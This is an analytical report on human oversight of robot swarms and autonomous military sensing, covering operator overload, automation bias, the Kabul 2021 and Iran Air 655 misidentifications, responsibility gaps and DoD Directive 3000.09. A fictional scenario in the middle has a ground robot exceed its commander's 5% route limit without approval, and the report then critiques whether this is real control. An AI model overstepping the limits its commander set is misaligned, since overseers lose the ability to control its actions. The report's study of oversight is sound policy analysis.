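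The commander was overloaded for the highest share of time in a session with 26 simulated robots, run from a hotel conference room. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when the team was struggling with a failed radio network and had almost no robots moving. Important visitors also seem to have contributed to overload. During the 35 minutes they watched on 16 November, the commander was overloaded 16% of the time.

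The number of robots therefore explains little by itself. Both commanders said picking individual robots for a task was hard work, and one felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose. At one point the software was mixing real and simulated drones, and this commander had to select only simulated ones, knowing a mistake could endanger people near the real ones.

In a laboratory experiment on sudden changes in the number of drones, Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload. Adding or removing two drones barely affected accuracy, though people tended to feel a little busier after a small cut than if the number had never changed. Accuracy fell when eight drones were added and rose when eight were removed. Hunt and colleagues suggest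 that designers could use large changes to clear the leftover workload. Only large cuts look safe for this, since large increases reduced accuracy.

### What the commander could see and stop

The robots at Fort Campbell needed a clear line of sight to a mobile-phone mast, and those inside buildings were out of contact. At times the position reports arrived at least half a minute late. With a 30-second delay, a drone flying at 5 metres a second would be 150 metres from where the display showed it. "We were flying blind," one commander told Adams and colleagues, though the team kept issuing orders.

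On 17 November the wind gusted to 28 miles an hour. The commander launched a mission plan at 13:31, but the display was not receiving position reports. Almost immediately, drones of an older model began to fall. The commander had a recall command but could not start using it to bring back the rest of that model until 13:37, after the position reports had resumed.

The exercise also left out the hardest part of sensing, which is recognizing what is in view. Printed markers stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs, so nobody had to decide whether a man was carrying a pipe or a rifle. A robot read a marker and looked up its meaning in a table, which could trigger a response. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software would make more mistakes and might increase the commander's workload. Their team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors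 because the pictures were poor and the radio network could carry few of them, so a commander who doubted a robot's identification would have had little to check it against.

The commander supervised the robots on the loop, with the power to start a phase, issue a new order, stop a robot or recall it. But one commander said there was no real way to change a mission plan when new threats appeared, so the commanders responded with separate orders. The same commander found running a plan fairly light work, but warned that "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences." Some of the workload scores may therefore have been low because there was little the commander could change.

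### Accepting the machine's advice

The quickest way to raise N is to shorten each intervention, which an operator can do by approving recommendations without checking them. If examining a recommendation properly takes two minutes, pressing "approve" takes five seconds, and the neglect time is ten minutes, the simple formula gives 6 robots for the careful operator and 121 for the careless one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, therefore makes a supervisor look more capable on this measure.

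Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for over-reliance on AI in a survey experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more prone to over-reliance. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and AI was much less capable then, so the result is a poor guide to how a trained crew would treat a system that has been right all month.

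*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises more recent work. In one experiment, AI help improved the assessments of military intelligence analysts who were short of time, but was of limited use when the information was ambiguous or contradictory. Hermanns and Teubner found that time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, particularly in complex tasks or when the AI was unreliable. An operator would face the same pressure if several robots called at the same time.

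Over-reliance is hard to detect from results alone. If software labels 95 of 100 contacts correctly, an operator who approves every label is right 95% of the time, and a commander reading the log may see an excellent record. A better test is to insert recommendations known to be wrong into training sessions and count how many the operator rejects.

### Command instead of control

Because nobody can check every action of a hundred robots, some researchers would no longer require it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "meaningful human command" should replace "meaningful human control", a standard many people have proposed for autonomous weapons. They define control as direct oversight by a person with enough understanding and time to step in. They object that an enemy can jam the communications link this requires, and that waiting for a person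 sacrifices the machine's speed.

Their alternative comes from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, setting limits, and leaving the method to them. A fictional scenario shows how this might work with a ground robot. A soldier is badly wounded, and aircraft can't collect him because of the threat from anti-aircraft weapons. The commander orders the robot to take him to surgery, and its software offers three routes:

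- a fast one over open ground, where the enemy would probably see it
- a trail partly hidden by trees, which may be blocked
- a well-hidden route that is steep and slow and might drain the battery

The commander picks the trail and puts concealment ahead of speed. The robot must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the travel time, the robot must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

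On the way, the robot raises more dust than expected, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3% to the journey, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the trail, and the detour would add 7%. The robot sends a message asking for guidance, but the message fails because the robot is in a radio dead zone. Its software starts the detour anyway, because the purpose of the order was to save the soldier. Partway round, the message gets through and the commander approves. The soldier reaches the hospital.

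Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working properly, much as it would with a human driver. In this case they are probably right. On an hour's journey, 5% is three minutes and 7% is just over four, so the robot exceeded its limit by about a minute, and the soldier could have died if it had waited at the tree. They also argue that people remain responsible when a machine chooses the route, because a chain of people decided to deploy it and set its limits.

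### Is approving a plan the same as controlling it?

One objection is that the commander approved one route and the robot took another. The commander's later approval mattered only if the commander could still have refused and the robot could still have turned back. It was easy to agree in this scenario because the detour was short and the soldier was stable. If the detour had led through a village and drawn enemy fire onto it, the commander would have found out only when the robot was already there.

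Supporters can reply that commanders have always accepted this with human subordinates, who are often out of contact for hours. But a human driver knows many things that the order leaves out, such as not to park beside a school under fire. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not carry over to machines and rely instead on testing, certification and training with the robot beforehand. That could work for routes and speeds, but it is much harder to certify how software will act in a situation nobody thought to test.

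They also want to judge whether command is meaningful more by outcomes than by individual actions, but outcomes can mislead. If the detour had carried a one-in-five risk of hitting a mine, four in five such journeys would still have reached the hospital, and in those cases the commander would have had good reason to think the robot's judgement was sound. Anyone judging by outcomes therefore also needs to review the risks the software took, including on missions that went well.

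Much of the trouble in the scenario comes from an incomplete order. The commander told the robot when to send a message but not what to do if the message failed, although losing contact is one of the most predictable problems a robot faces in battle. Adding "If you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10%, but stay under the trees" would have made the detour the commander's own decision.

Borghoff and colleagues simulated a stricter arrangement, with two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast. Each human authorisation covered one confirmed threat and expired after 15 seconds. In the runs that tested this, no mission started without an authorisation. But one authorisation could start more than one mission against the same target before it expired, so anyone who took it as permission for a single action would have been wrong.

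In the same simulation, the researchers let the software that drove a vehicle also enforce the safety veto. When they simulated an attacker taking over that software, the veto prevented no collisions, while a separate program that checked every command prevented all of them. In the evacuation scenario, the robot's own software both tracked the 5% limit and decided to exceed it. A separate program enforcing that limit would have left the wounded soldier beside the fallen tree, so separate enforcement would be a poor choice for limits on travel time but a good one for keeping out of a minefield or obeying an order not to fire. The commander has to specify which limits the robot may exceed before it leaves.

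## Who answers when a tracked target is misidentified: Kabul 2021 and Iran Air 655

No government appears to have published an inquiry into a lethal mistake involving an unmanned boat, a ground robot or a field of buried sensors. The best public evidence on how a misidentified track leads to deaths therefore comes from an aerial drone and a crewed ship. In Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians after about eight hours of surveillance. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. People made both decisions, but they relied on information combined from several sensors and teams.

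### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces expected another attack, and a strike cell in Qatar was assigned to disrupt such plots, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The cell had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

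On 29 August the strike cell picked out a white Corolla and followed it through the city. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American humanitarian organisation (JURIST, *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors*, 2021). The table compares the cell's interpretations, as military officials later described them, with what reporters and investigators found.

| What the drones showed | How the military read it | The likely truth |
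|---|---|---|
| The car stopped at a house | A visit to an Islamic State compound | A stop at the home of Ahmadi's boss |
| Ahmadi collected a bag | Possible explosives | A laptop |
| Men loaded containers into the car | Possible explosives | Water |
| A second blast followed the missile | Proof of a bomb in the car | Probably a gas tank |

Each observation fitted an aid worker almost as well as an attacker. Suppose the staff had started with a 1-in-50 chance that this was the right car. If they treated each of the three observations before the strike as five times as likely with an attacker as with an innocent driver, the chance would rise to 72%. If the true ratio was only 1.2, the chance would rise to about 3%.

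The missile struck after Ahmadi had parked at his family's home. It killed him, two other men and seven children, the youngest two years old, according to a list by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that there was evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch.

### The inspector general's findings

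General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of CENTCOM, admitted "a tragic mistake" in September, CBS News reported. The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, then ordered a second review by someone outside the strike planners' chain of command, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, spent 45 days on it. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

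Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief). Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the result "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

After his investigation, Said recommended that strike cells adopt procedures to counter confirmation bias, share information better during an operation, and review how they check for civilians before firing. Countering confirmation bias probably matters most. Said defended the staff by pointing out that they had hours to digest what he had studied for weeks. But eight hours is long enough to assign one person to argue that the driver is innocent and to ask what an innocent driver would be doing differently.

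Said left decisions about discipline to the commanders. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one, after Austin accepted the advice of two senior generals, including McKenzie.

Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from one he considered "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. The objection is sound, because other strikes also involve following a suspect by video and inferring his intentions. Outsiders can do little to test this objection, because the Pentagon released only a fact sheet. The full report is classified to protect sources and methods, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

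### Seven minutes over the Gulf

Far more is public about the Vincennes. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. It combines the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the combat system that linked the ship's radar, computers and missiles.

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and had followed them into Iran's territorial waters. At 06:47 GMT, Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's radar detected the Airbus almost at once. Two missiles hit it about seven minutes later. Captain Will Rogers had known about the plane for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire.

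The first mistake was misidentifying the Airbus. Warships send out a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The Airbus answered only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. After selecting the Airbus, an operator left his equipment querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered in Mode II, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced an F-14.

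The crew then read ambiguous facts in that light, much as the strike cell did in Kabul. The flight was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable. It was about three nautical miles from the centre of its 20-mile-wide air corridor. It did not answer the ship's warnings, but the warnings did not clearly identify the intended aircraft, and the pilot was probably listening to air traffic control instead.

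The Navy missed two chances to correct the mistake. One of the Vincennes crew jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, decided that the aircraft was an airliner, but he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his view, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's history office.

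In the last half-minute before his decision, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending towards him. The tapes show it climbing until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, and the officer advising him on air threats did not check it on the small display at his own console. The Aegis data were correct, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on them alone. The crew's error was the reverse of automation bias, because they trusted one another over the system.

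### One number, two aircraft

Ships in the area shared their tracks over Link 11, a radio data link that gave each track a four-digit number. The number 4474 referred to two different aircraft within four minutes. The times below come from the tapes.

| Time (GMT) | Number for the Airbus | What 4474 referred to |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 4474, assigned by the Vincennes | The Airbus |
| 06:48 | 4131, assigned by the Sides and adopted by the Vincennes | Nothing, once the Vincennes dropped it |
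| 06:51 | 4131 | A friendly military aircraft over 100 miles away, reported by the British destroyer HMS Manchester |
| 06:52 | 4131 | The same aircraft, which a Vincennes operator called up for five seconds |

Someone who still thought of the Airbus as 4474 could therefore have asked for its altitude and been given another aircraft's. Cox states as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of an American jet approaching its carrier. *The Vincennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the swap as one possible explanation.

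The speeds support Cox. The aircraft that the operator called up at 06:52 was flying at 448 knots, and two crew members later remembered the Airbus flying at 445 and 450 knots. According to the tapes, the Airbus never exceeded about 385 knots before the missiles hit.

The timing supports him less. The number 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, so it was gone by about 06:53:45, roughly when the false altitude reports began to reach Rogers. A swapped number may have started the belief that the Airbus was descending, but it probably can't explain why the reports continued until the missiles left the ship.

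The US Department of Defense's inquiry said that no such crossover occurred, because track number 4131 never stood for two aircraft at once. But that doesn't address 4474, the number that was reassigned from one aircraft to another. Fogarty preferred a psychological explanation: under stress, the petty officer who made most of the reports may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. He may also have read out the range, which others mistook for altitude. Three others on watch also believed that the Airbus was descending, but they shared the same voice circuits and may have been repeating him.

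### No negligence, and a payment without liability

Fogarty found that no American had been negligent and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Fogarty also held that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly over a battle. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further and assigned Iran the main share.

Crowe's own first account of the shooting was wrong. Time reported that he had told the public the aircraft was descending at 7,500 feet. He later admitted that he had also wrongly placed the Vincennes in international waters.

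The senior reviewers disagreed on whether the false altitude reports mattered. Crowe thought they probably hadn't settled the decision, but General George Crist, then head of CENTCOM, wrote that the last one "may have been pivotal". Crist also criticised the air-threat adviser for not trying to confirm what he passed on. An administrative censure followed, but the defense secretary directed that it "should be withdrawn", according to another copy of the US Department of Defense's report. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his tour in command.

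Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two countries settled in 1996. The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Its figure of $213,103.45 per passenger is that total divided by all 290 dead, including the crew, so it does not show what any family received.

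### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would make it impossible to hold anyone fairly responsible for such deaths. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a weapon chooses its own target, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
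3. Blaming the designers is unfair if they disclosed the risk of error, because they cannot predict or control what the machine chooses.
4. Blaming the commander is unfair because the commander's orders no longer determine the target.
5. Blaming the machine is pointless, because nothing done to it would count as punishment.

He concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons.

Kabul and Iran Air 655 cast doubt on the first premise. People chose both targets, yet nobody answered for the deaths in Sparrow's sense. He could reply that somebody could have been held responsible, but the Pentagon decided against it. That reply works if some individual was seriously at fault. If Said was right that the failure was spread across many people, a responsibility gap can arise even without autonomy.

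The second premise leaves out the state and everyone who contributed to the track. The third holds only for honest and careful designers. A company that hid a known fault, or never tested its software in rain, can fairly be blamed for what follows.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. A commander may be unable to predict which boat an autonomous weapon will attack but can know how often it mistakes fishing boats for warships. A commander who sends a weapon with an error rate of one in twenty into a fishing ground is accepting that risk, and can fairly be held responsible for doing so. This reply to the premise fails if nobody measured the error rate or if someone withheld it from the commander. The fifth premise seems right for any machine now in service.

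### Four replies, tested on a wrong track

A hypothetical case shows how far the law could fill the gap. A contractor's sensor boat detects a dhow, and the boat's software labels the dhow an attack craft. A partner navy's fusion software merges the dhow's track with that of a speedboat that passed ten minutes earlier. An analyst at a shared headquarters marks the combined track as hostile. An American captain has 90 seconds to decide and no picture of the target. He opens fire and kills six fishermen.

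Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Article 86 of the first Additional Protocol applies it to superiors who knew of a breach, or should have known of it from the information they had, and did not take feasible steps against it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent and report breaches. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts command responsibility as part of the law of war.

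The doctrine fits the invented case badly because the contractor's staff and the partner's analyst are not the captain's subordinates, and an honest mistake may not be a breach. The doctrine would fit better if a fleet commander knew that crews were firing on unchecked tracks and let them continue, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a similar situation. An officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner's AI, based on 16 hours of work by analysts the officer has never met. The article says that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for this decision, and it treats Articles 86 and 87 as the legal basis for sharing accountability. That basis is weak when the errors are made by a partner's analysts, because the officer does not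 command them.

Its practical suggestions are better. A legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and a second authority would have to approve recommendations from partners above a set risk threshold. In the dhow case, the legal officer's question would have revealed that the captain had no independent evidence.

**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. It doesn't require a crime, and the contractor and the analyst can be liable as well as the captain. Its weakness is that small errors by different people can add up. If each of the four steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, almost 8% of tracks contain at least one error. A court that examined each person in turn might still find that all of them had taken reasonable care. It would be better to sue whichever organisation connected the steps without testing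 the whole chain.

American law makes it hard to sue the government when its forces misidentify a target in wartime. Families of those killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the government keeps its immunity for combat activities in wartime.

**Product liability** would let the fishermen's families sue a manufacturer over a defective product, in some kinds of case without proving carelessness. In the invented case, the labelling software and the fusion software might each meet its specification and fail only in combination, so each company could blame the other. The Aegis system raised a similar problem. It performed as designed, but the design left altitude off the large screens. The 1992 ruling also dismissed the Iran Air families' claims against companies that had helped build Aegis. A separate defence often protects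 a US contractor that followed government specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about.

**State responsibility** is best suited to cases involving a wrong track, because it does not require finding the individual who caused the error. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, and usually for those of contractors acting on its instructions. The United States would be responsible for its captain's shot no matter who mislabelled the dhow. The partner's responsibility is harder to establish, since supplying a bad track in good faith may not break any rule.

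The reply has two serious limits. A state owes reparation only for an unlawful act, and it can argue that a reasonable mistake is lawful, so governments prefer to pay without admitting liability. Victims also usually need their own government to press the claim. Iran pressed its claim and waited almost eight years for a settlement. The Afghan government had collapsed two weeks before the Kabul strike, so Ahmadi's relatives had no government likely to take up their case.

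State responsibility can therefore compensate the fishermen's families, but it does not identify the person Sparrow wants to hold to account. The best candidate is the official who approved the whole chain of sensors, software and partners for use. Unlike the captain, that official had months to find out how often the chain was wrong. A navy could name this official in writing before the first patrol, so that a specific person would have to answer for a mistake even when many people were involved.

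### What an investigator would need

None of these replies is much use if nobody can reconstruct how the error arose. The Vincennes inquiry is a good model because it had more than 300 exhibits, and its gaps are as instructive as its contents. For a track built by several sensors and units, the records should include:

- **Raw data from every sensor**, including readings that nobody passed on. Fogarty had no data tapes from the other ships and had to rely on their crews' testimony.
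- **The history of each track:** every number it carried, and every merger, split and deletion, all timed by synchronised clocks.
- **What each person's screen showed and which controls they used.** The Vincennes tapes reveal that one operator pressed the same button more than 20 times. But investigators could not recover the console actions of Rogers, his air-threat adviser or the officer who shared his authority to release weapons.
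- **Every conversation, including those inside the ship or headquarters.** The Vincennes recorded its main radio channels, but the internal circuit that carried the altitude reports is not on the inquiry's list of recordings. This is probably why nobody can settle who first said "descending".
- **The software version, its settings and its stated confidence**, with any doubts about its training data. The Cove proposes much the same for strikes that an AI recommends.
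- **Orders and authority:** the rules of engagement, who could approve or stop an attack at each moment, and when control changed hands.
- **Doubts that people raised and what happened to them.** Two men aboard the Sides identified the flight as an airliner, and one remembered reporting it to the officer in charge of the watch, who did not recall hearing it.
- **Earlier faults and near misses**, which show what the commander and the manufacturer already knew.
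- **Evidence from the place that was hit**, including survivors' accounts and the identities of the dead.

Investigators should secure these records before they interview anyone. One of the Vincennes crew remembered the Airbus being at 7,800 feet when the missiles struck. The tapes show that it passed that height about half a minute later, as it fell into the sea, so he had apparently remembered a real altitude but the wrong time.

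The tapes survived because a courier took them to a naval laboratory two days after the shootdown, and the laboratory signed for them. A contractor or partner navy might have no duty to hand over its data so quickly. Before the fleet accepts tracks from either one, it should get the supplier to agree that an investigator from outside the chain of command can demand the data.

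## Where the rules separate a sensor from a weapon

The missiles that hit Iran Air 655 and Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul worked as designed, but the people who fired them had misidentified their targets. Armed forces have written most of their rules for weapons, so oversight of unmanned sensing depends heavily on when a sensor, or the software that interprets its data, counts as part of a weapon. In the United States, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023.

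### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons by which decisions an operator makes. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software in a semi-autonomous system may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon.

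The Congressional Research Service separates autonomous weapons from "human on the loop" weapons, but the directive counts both as autonomous. A weapon that fires by itself under human supervision therefore needs the same senior review as an unsupervised one, unless an exemption applies.

Under the directive, a specific target group must be a particular set of objects, such as one flotilla of enemy vessels. A class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. An officer who approves an attack on "any fast boat in this area" has not selected a target under this definition.

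The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, whether steered by a person or by software. It also excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", but relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "weapon system". The dictionary has long defined the term as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. A sensor boat could count as part of a weapon system if a destroyer could not find its target without it. The directive would then exclude the boat as an unarmed platform but cover it as part of a weapon system. The explicit exclusion probably takes precedence, but the text does not settle the conflict.

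The directive's purpose also concerns the use of force rather than sensing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* describes the aim as reducing failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". In Kabul, the strike cell intended to hit the white Corolla. Nobody intended to target an aid worker, so a generous reader could still call the strike unintended. On a literal reading, though, an accurate missile strike based on a false track is not a failure.

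Two clauses apply indirectly to sensors. The first requires designers of covered weapons to use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. The second requires officials to verify, before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, that someone is monitoring changes in its "data inputs". If a sensor boat supplied those inputs, they would have good reason to ask how often the boat's tracks are wrong.

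### The senior review and its exemptions

Three officials carry out the senior review twice. Before formal development, they check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Before fielding, they look for realistic test results and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.

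A weapon needs a new review if a substantial change to its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets takes it outside the earlier approval. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs a review. Under these rules, a sentry gun that can fire at people automatically would need one even if soldiers never used that mode. This is a better rule than relying on an order not to use the mode, which may be all that keeps South Korea's SGR-A1 from firing automatically.

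The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect crewed platforms, or bases with people on them, from urgent or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

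Weapons in the two supervised groups may engage only "materiel" targets, and an operator must be able to stop them before they do unacceptable damage. All exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

The exemption the Pentagon added in 2023 for weapons that defend unmanned vessels is wider than the one for weapons that defend crewed ships. Weapons on crewed ships qualify only if they provide local defence against attacks that are urgent or come in large numbers, and neither limit applies to weapons defending unmanned vessels. If an Iranian boat carrying a towline slowly approached a Saildrone, a supervised gun protecting the drone might qualify, but the same gun protecting a destroyer with hundreds of people aboard from that boat probably would not.

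The drafters may have thought that unmanned vessels need more freedom because they have no crew aboard to react. But "materiel" is a weak limit, since older editions of the Pentagon's dictionary list ships and aircraft as materiel without excluding those with people aboard. An updated directive could confine the exemption to targets with nobody aboard, such as missiles and drones.

### What a weapons lawyer examines

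Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no procedure or deadline and does not require the state to publish its conclusion. Few of the protocol's more than 170 parties have publicly described a regular procedure.

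The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, reviewers consider three main questions: whether a specific rule bans this kind of weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a military target.

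These questions work well for a new bullet or a blinding laser, but a buried seismic sensor passes all three because it injures nobody. Software that mistakes one dhow in twenty for an attack craft also passes if reviewers examine it alone. If they then review the missile separately, they will find that it reliably hits the coordinates it receives, and they will miss that the combination kills fishermen.

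Whether Article 36 covers sensors depends mostly on the meaning of "means of warfare". A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, which experts drew up at Harvard, limits the term to weapons, weapon systems and platforms used for attack. Under that definition, the article does not cover a boat used only to watch a harbour. A boat that supplies tracking data for a torpedo attack is a harder case, because the attack depends on that data.

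A sensing system might also fall under the article as part of a "method of warfare." In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the article as covering how forces use weapons as well as the weapons themselves. A navy that starts firing on tracks it has not confirmed with its own sensors is arguably using a new method, even if every device involved is old. This seems the better reading because the danger comes from how the devices work together, but states have not clearly accepted it.

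### Four ways to connect a boat to a weapon

Suppose a navy at war sends an unarmed USV, similar to Sea Hunter, to follow an enemy submarine. The navy could connect the boat to its weapons in several ways, which the directive treats very differently.

| Arrangement | Category under the directive | Senior review | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat only follows the submarine | Unarmed platform, not covered | No | The boat keeps following or goes home |
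| The boat sends its track to a destroyer, whose crew decides whether to fire | Boat not covered, homing torpedo semi-autonomous | No | The crew has only an old track |
| Software assigns a weapon to each track and an officer approves each attack | Semi-autonomous, if the software is part of a weapon system | No | No attack |
| Software assigns the weapon and attacks unless an officer vetoes it | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Yes, unless exempt | The attack may go ahead |

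A boat that only follows a submarine needs no approval under the directive, however freely its software chooses its course. That is reasonable as long as nobody fires on the basis of its reports. A bad decision by the software could still cause a collision or a confrontation with the submarine, but rules for weapons are not much help with either.

Adding the destroyer, whose crew can fire, does not change the boat's legal category, but the boat's track may now determine where a torpedo goes. The directive treats a homing weapon as semi-autonomous only if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the selected target is the only one within the seeker's view, which depends on a recent and accurate track. If the track is 15 minutes old when the torpedo's seeker switches on, a submarine moving at 8 knots may be anywhere within 2 nautical miles of its recorded position, an area of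 about 12.6 square nautical miles. A friendly or neutral submarine might also be in that area. The torpedo's semi-autonomous status would then depend partly on data from a boat that the directive does not regulate.

Software used for intelligence and targeting may fall outside the directive if officials regard it as an information system. The Pentagon already uses such software, called Maven Smart System, which its deputy secretary made an official long-term programme in March 2026, according to CSIS. If the software counts as part of a weapon system, the whole system is semi-autonomous when an officer approves each target.

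The directive doesn't set a minimum time for an officer to approve an attack or require evidence from an independent source. An officer could approve 20 attacks in a minute, spending three seconds on each, and the system would stay in the same category as if the officer had spent an hour on each. The main protection is the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level, so it is hard to show that anyone has failed to meet the requirement.

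If the software attacks unless a person vetoes it, it can select and engage a target by itself, so the senior review applies. The exemption for defending unmanned vessels would not cover a navy that is hunting a submarine, though it might if the submarine attacked the vessel. A commander can't avoid the review by changing a setting on software already approved to ask a person before attacking, because the directive forbids combatant commanders to modify weapons this way without a new approval.

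Requiring approval for each attack differs most from allowing a veto when the officer is busy. Suppose the software proposes 200 attacks, 3% of them on wrong targets, and the officer has time to examine 180. The 20 unexamined attacks do not happen if each needs approval, but they all go ahead if the officer must veto them, with an average of 0.6 wrong targets among them. Delays on the link make this worse by shortening the time to decide. If the officer has 20 seconds to object, but the picture takes 10 seconds to arrive and the veto takes 5 seconds to return, the officer has only 5 seconds to decide.

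The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version drops this explicit requirement, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies it. The next version should explicitly require weapons that attack unless vetoed to hold fire when they lose contact.

### New orders in 2026

The Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026. It is unclassified but unpublished, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders know about the new edition from a Bloomberg article that NDTV carried. The doctrine anticipates AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and warns that fast-moving wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for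 obeying the law of war.

Doctrine does not approve any weapon, so software that acts unless someone vetoes it still needs the senior review. But officers train by it, and officials use it to decide what to buy. A passage on checking evidence suggests that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target, but this works only if the platforms observed the target separately.

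President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the new version and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 rules presumably remain in force.

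The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. That requirement applies to AI used anywhere in national security, so it could cover tracking software on an unarmed boat, which the directive does not. The memorandum gives no error rates or time limits, so the requirement's effect depends largely on the testing methods the memorandum also ordered.

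It also aims to stop any company from disabling or materially changing a military AI system without the government's approval. The Pentagon had earlier fallen out with the AI company Anthropic, which insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A commander in battle has good reason not to depend on a supplier's consent. But a contractor that finds a dangerous fault in a sensor boat's software will need a fast way to get a fix approved.

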